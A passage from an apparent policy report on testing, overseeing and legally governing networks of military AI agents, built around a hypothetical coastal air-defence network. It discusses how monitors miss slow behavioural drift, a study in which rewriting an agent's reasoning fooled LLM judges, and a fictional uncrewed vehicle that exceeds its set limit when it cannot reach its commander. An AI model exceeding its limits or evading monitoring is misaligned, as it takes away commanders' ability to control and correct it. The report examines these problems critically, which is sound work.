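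| Testers can measure and explain how the whole differs from its parts | The same scenarios run with different arrangements of agents | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
| They can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Natural language has no complete specification |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Planted faults | Results cover only the faults they plant |
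| They can detect new capabilities or goals in the network | Monitoring for changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues did not assess it because assessing it requires experiments with people and a stable record of the system's performance for judging people's reliance on the system. They call this the largest gap. Even if a force could support all ten claims, it would still need evidence that the officer can intervene.

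The methods are also immature. Many exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command posts. One proposal is to have a language model judge an agent's recorded steps, which would be much cheaper than paying experts. But in one study that the review cites, researchers raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% by changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same.

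The gaps may be smaller than the review suggests, because official documents describe formal procedures better than they describe what experienced test teams do. For now, the ten claims are more useful as a research plan than as a list of guarantees to demand from a supplier.

### More than a million combinations

A network of ten components with four settings each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of settings. Testing them all at one minute each would take nearly two years nonstop, and an eleventh component with four settings would quadruple that time.

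Testers avoid running every full combination of settings by covering every pair instead. Ten components with four settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, which makes 720 to cover. One test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. Covering every triple takes perhaps 150 tests, because there are 7,680 combinations.

The method works well if most faults depend on only two or three settings. That is a reasonable assumption for much conventional software, but Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated it for networks of agents. A coastal failure might happen only when fog, a jammed link, a late ferry, a new version of the classifier and a battery in its missile mode occur together. A suite of 150 tests designed to cover every combination of three settings would include that combination of five only about 14% of the time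 (150 / 4⁵).

The calculation also assumes that each component has four known settings. An agent's memory has no such list of settings, so even testing all million combinations would cover only one state of that memory.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

A system can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. This value is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the results.

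Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in all. A rate of one in 1,000 may still be too high for the coast, where it would mean about one failure on a night with 1,000 tracks.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
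| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The system must stay unchanged throughout the trials. Suppose the coastal forces can run ten realistic trials a day and each of the four owners updates its part twice a year. The network then changes about every 45 days, allowing about 450 trials between changes. Even if none of them fails, those trials show only that the failure rate is below about one in 150. Some earlier results may still count after a small update, but someone has to explain why.

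The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 minor variations on each of 100 raids, they may provide little more information than 100 trials, for which the upper bound is 3%. Trials are also not independent if the agent remembers earlier ones. Testers can reset its memory before each trial, but then the tested agent differs from the one in service, which keeps its memory from night to night.

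Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable. It can reveal faults in the software, but its results are only as accurate as its model of radar, weather, people and the enemy. A force could run 3,000 simulated raids and then check the simulation's predictions against the results of a smaller number of live trials.

Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether connecting agents has improved anything. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that seven had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. If a buyer tests two networks only once each, the one that performs better could easily have done so by chance.

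### Limits and rules that reduce what needs testing

One way to make testing manageable is to approve a network only for limited conditions. Developers of self-driving cars state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then choose test scenarios within those limits. The coastal network could be approved only for drones over water, when visibility is above two kilometres and every link is working.

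Good results would then support a claim about those nights, but not about operating in fog or with a jammed link. The force also needs a reliable way to tell when conditions have moved outside the limits, and an enemy will try to make that happen. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations developed with 49 specialists, advises setting such limits early in a system's life. That makes sense for testing too, because testers can't sample conditions until someone has defined them.

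Rules enforced at run time can further reduce what testers need to show. A separate program checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that breaks a rule. On the coast, the checker could block every recommendation to engage a track that has a civil aircraft's signal. Engineers may be able to prove before fielding that the checker applies this rule correctly, however the agent behaves.

The proof covers the rule but doesn't show that the inputs are correct. If the radar attaches the civil signal to the wrong track, the checker will protect the wrong aircraft. A rule such as "follow the commander's intent" is also too vague for such a proof.

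Some proposed systems guarantee only a stated probability that an agent will obey a rule. An agent that obeys 99.9% of the time still has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 1,000 independent actions. If an action must never happen, it is better to block it than to rely on the agent being very likely to obey.

### Evidence from systems in use

Richard and colleagues argue that some of the evidence has to be gathered after the agents are fielded, because the agents and their surroundings keep changing. Monitoring in service compares an agent's later behaviour with a baseline from repeated runs. For example, if the coastal agent normally requests film of about 50 tracks a night and begins to request 90, the monitor alerts the staff, who must then find out whether the agent has changed or the enemy has sent more drones.

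Monitoring is good at detecting sudden changes, but it misses errors that were present from the start, because they are part of the baseline. It can also miss a slow decline if the baseline keeps being updated. An agent that films 1% fewer attacking drones each week will film about 41% fewer after a year, though no single week looks unusual.

An untouched copy of the approved system helps staff detect slow changes. They feed the copy a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in use. If the answers differ, the system has changed since the testers approved it, though the newer answer may be better. The comparison cannot detect an error when both give the same wrong answer.

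Fielding a system in stages limits the damage it can do while evidence accumulates. The pairing program might first produce its list without showing it to anyone, while the officer works as before. It could then advise the officer on slow drones, and later on other targets. The silent stage would show how the program's list differs from the officer's, but not how the officer would behave after seeing the program's list. Three months without an attack would provide evidence about false alarms but not about missed attackers.

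An approval that expires limits how long old evidence counts. Richard and colleagues compare this with the periodic safety reviews of nuclear power plants. The coastal approval might last six months, and end sooner if an owner changes a part or monitoring finds a large shift in behaviour. A named person would then decide what to retest.

Letting an approval expire produces new evidence only if the force has people to run the new tests. If every small update cancels the approval, commanders may start renewing it without reading the results. US regulators let medical device makers agree certain kinds of change in advance, and a similar arrangement could free testers for larger changes. The approval should also cover what happens if it ends during an attack. The coastal network could lose its newest permissions first and fall back to a mode that the crew has practised.

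It is still unclear how large a change should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. A low threshold would use up the testers' time on harmless variation, while a high one would let the system change substantially before anyone checked it.

### British and American guidance

Testing the parts separately is not enough, and official guidance already reflects this. In April 2024 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office published a guide to testing AI after it has been integrated into a larger system. Richard and colleagues cite the guide on behaviour that testers cannot trace to a single component. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets further testing requirements.

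*Future Advantage Through Evaluation*, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in January 2026, defines testing and evaluation broadly as disciplined work to collect and analyse evidence to understand and improve systems, as well as to assure their safety. Boardman and McNeish, whose paper is not official British policy, include acceptance tests for both single systems and systems of systems. They also want people to watch for unwanted emergent behaviour after integration and to have a way to report any loss of control.

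The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, has proposed a "system card" for defence AI that would document a whole system instead of one model. For the coastal network, such a card could record which versions of the four parts the testers tried together. If one owner installed an update, everybody could see that the combination in use was no longer the one tested.

There is less guidance on testing agents. The 2026 review found that methods for monitoring a system's data are more mature than those for monitoring an agent's behaviour. Testers normally repeat old tests when a supplier declares a new software release, but they have no standard procedure for an agent that changes between releases. They also have no agreed way to tell whether an agent has sensibly changed its priorities or has begun to pursue the wrong goal.

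### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The US armed services test their own weapons, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the major tests and reports to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after years of weapon failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the recent cuts.

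In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

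The office had 82 civilians at the time, out of an authorised 126. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025 and that the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Programmes per authorised civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. This measures workload only roughly, since some posts were vacant before the cuts and some are administrative.

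GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said the cuts raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Halting one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

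The loss of expertise matters particularly for a network because its testers need to understand radar, weapons, communications and AI together. Hegseth's reorganisation also removed the testing office's senior civilian posts. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO found that these posts had put the testing office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

Many new systems also use a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding, which is outside the office's formal mandate. Military Times reports that the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

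Outsiders can also see less of the test results. In July 2026 the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). The Pentagon said that enemies could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible, but the reports also helped the public and researchers learn which weapons had problems. The Pentagon could address both concerns by publishing shorter versions without the most sensitive details.

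### Fielding early and learning in use

Further testing delays any protection the network would add. Suppose that eight of every 20 attacking drones get through the coast's present defences, and that five would get through the new network. With one 20-drone attack a month, 36 more drones would reach the port during another year of testing. Supporters of early fielding can also argue that no test range reproduces a real enemy, and that soldiers find problems designers did not foresee. The US Army's new command system has already changed in response to soldiers' complaints.

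This argument depends on the two numbers, eight and five, which somebody has to measure. If the new network actually lets ten drones through, a year of early use would let 24 more reach the port. So there must first be at least enough testing to show that the network is probably better than what it replaces.

Learning in use also depends on people noticing failures and correcting them. If the classifier labels a drone as a bird, the error may never be reported. Even a known weakness may go uncorrected, as with the identification system that Patriot batteries relied on.

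A first year without errors proves little about rare ones. If the battery makes one wrong engagement in 1,000 and fires 100 times a year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the first year without one. By then the crew may trust the network and the force may have retired the older equipment. The victims of a later error may be aircrew or ferry passengers who had no say in taking the risk.

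GAO's advice lies between the two positions. In a separate audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in programmes' acquisition strategies, test repeatedly as a design develops, and keep collecting users' views. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Frequent testing can speed up development because engineers find faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it needs testers throughout the process.

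Military Times reports no confirmed case of a flawed weapon reaching troops because of the 2025 cuts. That is somewhat reassuring, but the cuts are recent and fewer people are now looking for flaws. The case for early fielding is strongest when errors are visible and reversible and an independent team has time to study them. On the coast, a silent trial of the pairing program meets those conditions, but letting the battery fire without approval does not, because nobody can undo a wrong launch once the interceptor hits.

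## What do law and military policy require of human judgement?

Letting a battery fire without human approval is not necessarily illegal, even though nobody can undo a wrong launch. The law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) regulates how people plan and carry out attacks, and governments add their own policies on weapons that choose targets. Most of these rules concern a single weapon or a single attack, so applying them to a network takes some interpretation.

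### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined it, but states widely accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds everyone.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. On the coast, an attack drone is a military objective and a fisherman's camera drone is not, regardless of how the classifier labels them.

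Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no formula for this comparison. Shooting down a drone above a crowded ferry might be excessive if the drone is only taking pictures, but acceptable if it is carrying explosives towards a fuel terminal. A score of 0.95 for "hostile" isn't enough to make this judgement, because it contains no information about the ferry or what the drone could do.

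Under the rule of precautions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a network can raise the standard by making more checks practicable. If a slow drone is an hour away and a camera drone could film it in two minutes, the commander needs a good reason to attack without the footage.

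### Why the law does not require approval for each shot

These duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and in law one attack can include many shots. If the crew of a ship's automatic gun can reasonably foresee, when they set its limits, that it will hit only incoming missiles, they may have met their duties before the first shot.

At UN talks on autonomous weapons, the chair asked whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye answered in September 2026 that references to human control do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

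The argument for stricter control is that verification and proportionality depend on facts that change. A commander who gave the battery permission at dusk for six hours does not know at midnight that the ferry is running late. The duty to cancel an attack also achieves little if nobody can notice the problem.

Both arguments imply that somebody must be able to reasonably foresee what a permission to fire will lead to, though neither makes approval for each shot a general legal requirement. A short permission to fire at missiles in closed airspace is therefore fairly easy to defend, but a six-hour permission over busy fishing waters is much harder because the commander can't know who will enter the area.

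### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. A person may exercise judgement by approving each target or by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may act.

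A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but all aircraft of a certain model do not. The weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

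Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

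The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks by equipment, when those attacks are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers;
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment;
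- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review, and they must allow appropriate human judgement. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

The directive has two provisions on ending an engagement. Every weapon it covers must complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A loitering munition could meet this requirement by destroying itself at the edge of its area, with no operator watching. Operator-supervised weapons must also be designed to let people intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. This second provision is closer to what most people would call a stop button,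 but it doesn't apply to all autonomous weapons.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires the directive to be reviewed every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum also reversed several Biden administration oversight requirements.

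The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have finished the update or what it changes. The 2023 version is the latest public one.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the president signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warns that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He adds that the United States could lose its bases on an ally's territory after an accident there, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by deceiving a weapon.

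Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems. The 2023 directive covers these systems only when they are part of a weapon. If the new version also covers them when they are not, that would be the most important change for networks.

### Targeting doctrine and the rules for decision support

The revised US joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 would have AI help corroborate targets. Doctrine guides how staffs choose and strike targets, whereas the directive governs which weapons the department may develop and field. In its coverage of the doctrine, Bloomberg News reported the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

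That assurance depends on what the Pentagon means by "critical". Approving a strike is clearly critical. But if leaving a track off an officer's list is not, the statement could be true of a network in which software discards most of the candidates. The Pentagon's promise that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets leaves the same possibility open.

Decision-support systems have some rules of their own. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO asked officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how far they followed the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

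Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the GAO official who directed the review described the tenets as something the department has signalled it wants, not as a formal instruction. The office that helps teach them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. A weapon that needs senior review can't proceed without signatures or a waiver, while a decision-support project can apparently proceed with requirements that don't match the tenets.

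### Britain and NATO

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only advises. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. JSP 936 implements a 2022 policy that rules out weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle.

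If Britain ran the coastal network, the pairing program would therefore fall under JSP 936 even though it fires no weapons. This coverage is an advantage over the American directive. But "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". Four owners could also each assess the risks of their own part and still miss the risks the parts create together.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under governability, an AI application should allow appropriate interaction between people and machines, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles are a political commitment that each member applies through its own rules. Allies can use them to ask one another the same questions,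 but the principles don't specify which country's officer approves a shot.

### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 writing the elements of a possible agreement.

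GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, defines such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The measures include limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, which are four of the six limits a commander could set for the coastal battery. Another measure is to make the system unable to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

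The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes to the text. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Britain and China both welcomed the report.

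The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered a July draft of the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but it asked for two more rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

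The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon reaches it. The rule would suit the coastal battery's missile mode well, but its fit with the drone mode would be more doubtful, because many drones are civilian and the battery has only the label to go on.

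Seven countries then proposed that the convention's review conference in November 2026 open negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" a possible agreement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries had argued that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March.

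The experts may recommend that the instrument be legally binding, so a treaty remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the ICRC's reminder that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Support is wide, but it may not be enough under consensus rules, and the convention is unlikely to produce a binding text before 2028.

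| Rules | What they cover | What they ask of people | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Every attack, with any weapon | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Binding on states and individuals |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Binding within the department, with a waiver for senior review |
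| British 2022 policy and JSP 936 | AI throughout defence | Context-appropriate human involvement | Binding within the ministry |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI in defence | Appropriate human-machine interaction and a way to deactivate | Political commitment |
| UN elements (2026) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control | None by themselves |

### Applying the US directive to the coastal network

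Suppose the United States owned the coastal network and its lawyers classified each part separately under the 2023 directive.

| Part | Likely classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-track classifier | Not a weapon system | No, outside the directive |
| Camera drones | Unarmed vehicles | No, outside the directive |
| Pairing program | Not a weapon system | No, outside the directive |
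| Battery, firing only with the officer's approval | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, exempt |
| Battery, firing by itself at missiles heading for the port | Supervised autonomous weapon defending a base | No, exempt if the port counts as a base and operators can intervene |
| Battery, firing by itself at a lone slow drone | Autonomous weapon | Probably yes, because the attack is neither urgent nor overwhelming |

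The last two rows are sensible. The directive allows for threats that leave no time for approval, but this does not cover a drone an hour from the coast.

The network avoids senior review in its ordinary mode because the officer approves each launch. Suppose that on a night with 1,000 tracks, the software shows the officer 30 and the officer refuses one. Software alone has decided that 970 tracks will get no further attention, and the officer has changed one outcome among the other 30. The officer may have examined all 30 carefully or approved whatever was at the top of the list. The network's classification is the same in both cases because the directive sets no minimum time or information for an operator to "select" a target.

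Reviewers could instead treat the whole network as one weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and services they need to be self-sufficient. That definition might cover a radar that a missile can't work without. But the coastal battery has its own radar and can fight alone, so its owner could argue that the classifier and the pairing program are not part of the weapon. The network is a system of systems because its parts can operate independently, and that independence would keep most of it out of the review.

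The UN draft deals with this better, because a "functionally integrated combination" can include components from several owners. In the September transcript, the UN group's chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. On that reading, the coastal network would count as an autonomous weapon every night, even when the officer approves every launch, because it can fire at missiles by itself. The definition would still not establish whether the officer's approvals involve any real judgement.

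### Who answers for the combination

Some of the directive's duties do reach beyond a single part. A weapon's data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit them, so the army would have to be able to examine the labels its battery receives. Testing must include analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. Regional commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon, without approval, in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

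The regional commander is therefore the closest the directive comes to naming an official for the combination. On the coast, this would be the joint commander, who knows how the parts work together but owns none of them. A Pentagon working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review. The heads of the services, special operations command and defence agencies can ask for its advice, but the directive doesn't list regional commanders, who would have to go through one of those heads or the group's Joint Staff members.

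The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command may eventually take over some of this work, but the 2023 directive predates the proposal and gives the command no role in approvals.

Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. For networks, an update could require senior review whenever software determines which targets a person sees and that person lacks the time or information to question its choice. Almost every modern weapon depends on a sensor that filters something out, however, so a broad rule could leave reviewers with too many ordinary radars to assess. Limiting the rule to filters whose errors nobody could catch later would keep the number manageable. The coastal classifier would then need review if its "bird" labels hide tracks from the officer, but not if the officer can see every track near the port.

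### Several services and suppliers

If all parts of a network belong to one country, that country is responsible under international law for unlawful attacks by its forces, whichever service made the error. It can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the army's battery relied on a wrong label from the air force.

Holding a person responsible is harder. Criminal liability generally requires intent or knowledge, though recklessness is enough in some cases. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent. An officer who reasonably relied on a label from another service may have committed no crime, and the same may be true of the engineer who wrote the conversion rule and the duty officer who did not pass on a warning about an update. The law also allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, so civilians can die without anyone having broken it.

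Some states see this as a gap that new rules should fill. The experts' December draft says that responsibility can't pass to machines and asks states to investigate incidents. In a network, an investigation depends on records from the owner of every system. If the navy keeps its film for 90 days and headquarters deletes the agent's notes after a week, investigators may never learn why a track rose to the top of the list.

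Suppliers are held accountable mostly through their contracts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects if they followed reasonably precise specifications that the government approved and warned the government of dangers that only they knew about. It is unclear how this protection applies to learned software. "Correct on 98% of the test tracks" is a precise specification, but a government that approves it hasn't approved any particular mistake in the other 2%. The specifications may also leave out the connections between parts, so the owners need to name someone responsible for them.

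### A coalition with three sets of rules

Rules of engagement are a government's orders on when its military may use force. They must stay within the law, but they are often stricter than the law, for political or military reasons. Suppose three allied countries now share the coastal network, and each has its own rules of engagement.

| Country | Part | Its rule of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Classifier and battery | May fire at a track labelled hostile if an officer approves |
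| B | Camera drones | May support an attack only if two independent sources have identified the target |
| C | Pairing program | May not recommend an attack within 2 km of a passenger ship |

A slow track appears with a score of 0.93. Country B's drone films it, but cloud hides the details, so the footage gives an accurate position and nothing more. Country A's officer uses that position to time the launch. Because only one source has identified the target, Country B has, without anyone there deciding to, supported an attack that its own rules forbid.

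Later the track comes within 1.5 km of the ferry, and Country C's program removes it from the list, as its rule requires. Country A's officer, who would have been allowed to consider firing, sees the track disappear and may conclude that it was harmless. The program should have kept the track on the screen with a note that Country C could not recommend an attack.

If Country A's attack was lawful, Country B has broken its own policy but probably not international law. If the attack was unlawful, Country B could share responsibility under the general law on states, which covers knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. However, Country B may not know how the shared data store used its film. Country B could attach a condition to its data, such as "for warning and rescue only", but this works only if every gateway and translator passes the condition on.

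Allies may also have different treaty obligations. Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the convention that bans cluster munitions. A program that ranks every weapon in a coalition could put an American cluster munition at the top of a British officer's list. The convention allows its members to fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, but members may not expressly request these weapons when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs. The safest arrangement is for the program to use each officer's nationality to remove the weapons that officer may not request.

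In coalition air operations, each country traditionally has a representative at headquarters who can refuse its participation in a strike, a power known as the red card. If three representatives consult their rules one after another and each takes 40 seconds, the decision takes two minutes. That is fast enough for a slow drone, but not for a missile that leaves 30 seconds to decide. For the missile, the countries have to agree beforehand on what each part of the network may do, and the representatives exercise their judgement in setting those limits.

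Strict rules also reduce how often the network can act. If each of the three countries would permit 90% of the engagements that headquarters proposes, and they refuse for unrelated reasons, all three would permit only about 73% (0.9³). Software designed to save time will then tend to choose equipment from the countries that refuse least. If Country A also had camera drones, the software might stop sending requests to Country B, and the two-source rule would no longer restrain the coalition's attacks. The joint commander could detect this by recording each refusal and checking whether another country's equipment later carried out the same engagement.

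## Does the speed of war require removing human approval?

When a missile leaves only 30 seconds to decide, there may be no time to ask for human approval. Some officials and suppliers conclude from such cases that armed forces will have to let machines fire without it. The strength of that argument depends on the task.

### The argument from speed

The strongest argument for removing human approval is that hypersonic missiles and large drone swarms arrive too fast for a person to assess. An enemy will also jam the links used to request approval, so machines that need it will often do nothing. On this view, a rival that lets its machines act alone will have neither problem, and a force that insists on approval will lose to it without having protected anyone.

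This argument needs five premises, including one that its supporters often leave out.

| Premise | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Attacks leave too little time for a person to judge | Yes, by timing people and weapons for each task |
| Jamming will stop machines from asking | Largely, from wars in which both sides jam |
| Machines acting alone decide well enough (often unstated) | Yes, by trials against an opponent who tries to deceive them |
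| A rival that delegates more will win | Only in part, without a war between the two |
| Defeat would be worse than the machines' errors | No, this is a value judgement, though it depends on how many errors they make |

Even if all five premises hold for missile defence, they justify removing human approval only there, because many other decisions in a war do not have to be made in seconds.

### Meaningful human control

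Meaningful human control is a contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the standard, report that its supporters usually want operators to have training, clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to do so. Supporters also want the weapon to be predictable and well tested, and someone to be accountable for it from design to retirement.

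In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) also apply the standard to decision-support systems. They want people to be able to check whether the software's inferences are true, foresee the likely effects of following its advice, and reject that advice. Human approval of each strike does not meet this standard if the person had no real chance to refuse.

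They distinguish two kinds of time shortage. An inherent shortage comes from the threat itself, such as a nuclear missile that arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. An induced shortage comes from a force's own choices. Their example is Gaza, where Israeli sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that software had raised target output from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. These sources are unnamed, but the distinction doesn't depend on this case, because any headquarters can create a deadline by setting a quota.

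Amoroso and colleagues also point out that an operator who overrides the software gets the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the software. They propose training in how the software fails, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and designs that slow down high-stakes decisions. They would prefer a treaty requiring these measures but would accept including them in national military manuals.

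Some supporters of meaningful human control do not demand approval for every shot. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should adopt this standard and stop talking about humans in or on the loop. He compares a weapon to a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed. DiNapoli would let people exercise control at several stages, including development.

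### Command through intent and limits

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They model this on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that direct control gives up the speed of AI and depends on communication links that an enemy will attack.

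They illustrate this with a fictional story. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, with orders to favour concealment over speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

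Most people would want an ambulance to do the same. But a weapon that followed this rule would exceed its limits when nobody could object. Human command over weapons is therefore safer if a weapon that loses contact may use any freedom it already has but may not give itself more. Hepworth and colleagues' story doesn't test this restriction, because the vehicle carries a casualty and attacks nobody.

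In the Breaking Defense essay *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano argue that approval of the final strike comes too late, because software has by then positioned forces and ranked the targets. They also argue that approving every earlier step would be too slow. They propose building the commander's choices into the software so that those choices constrain every step.

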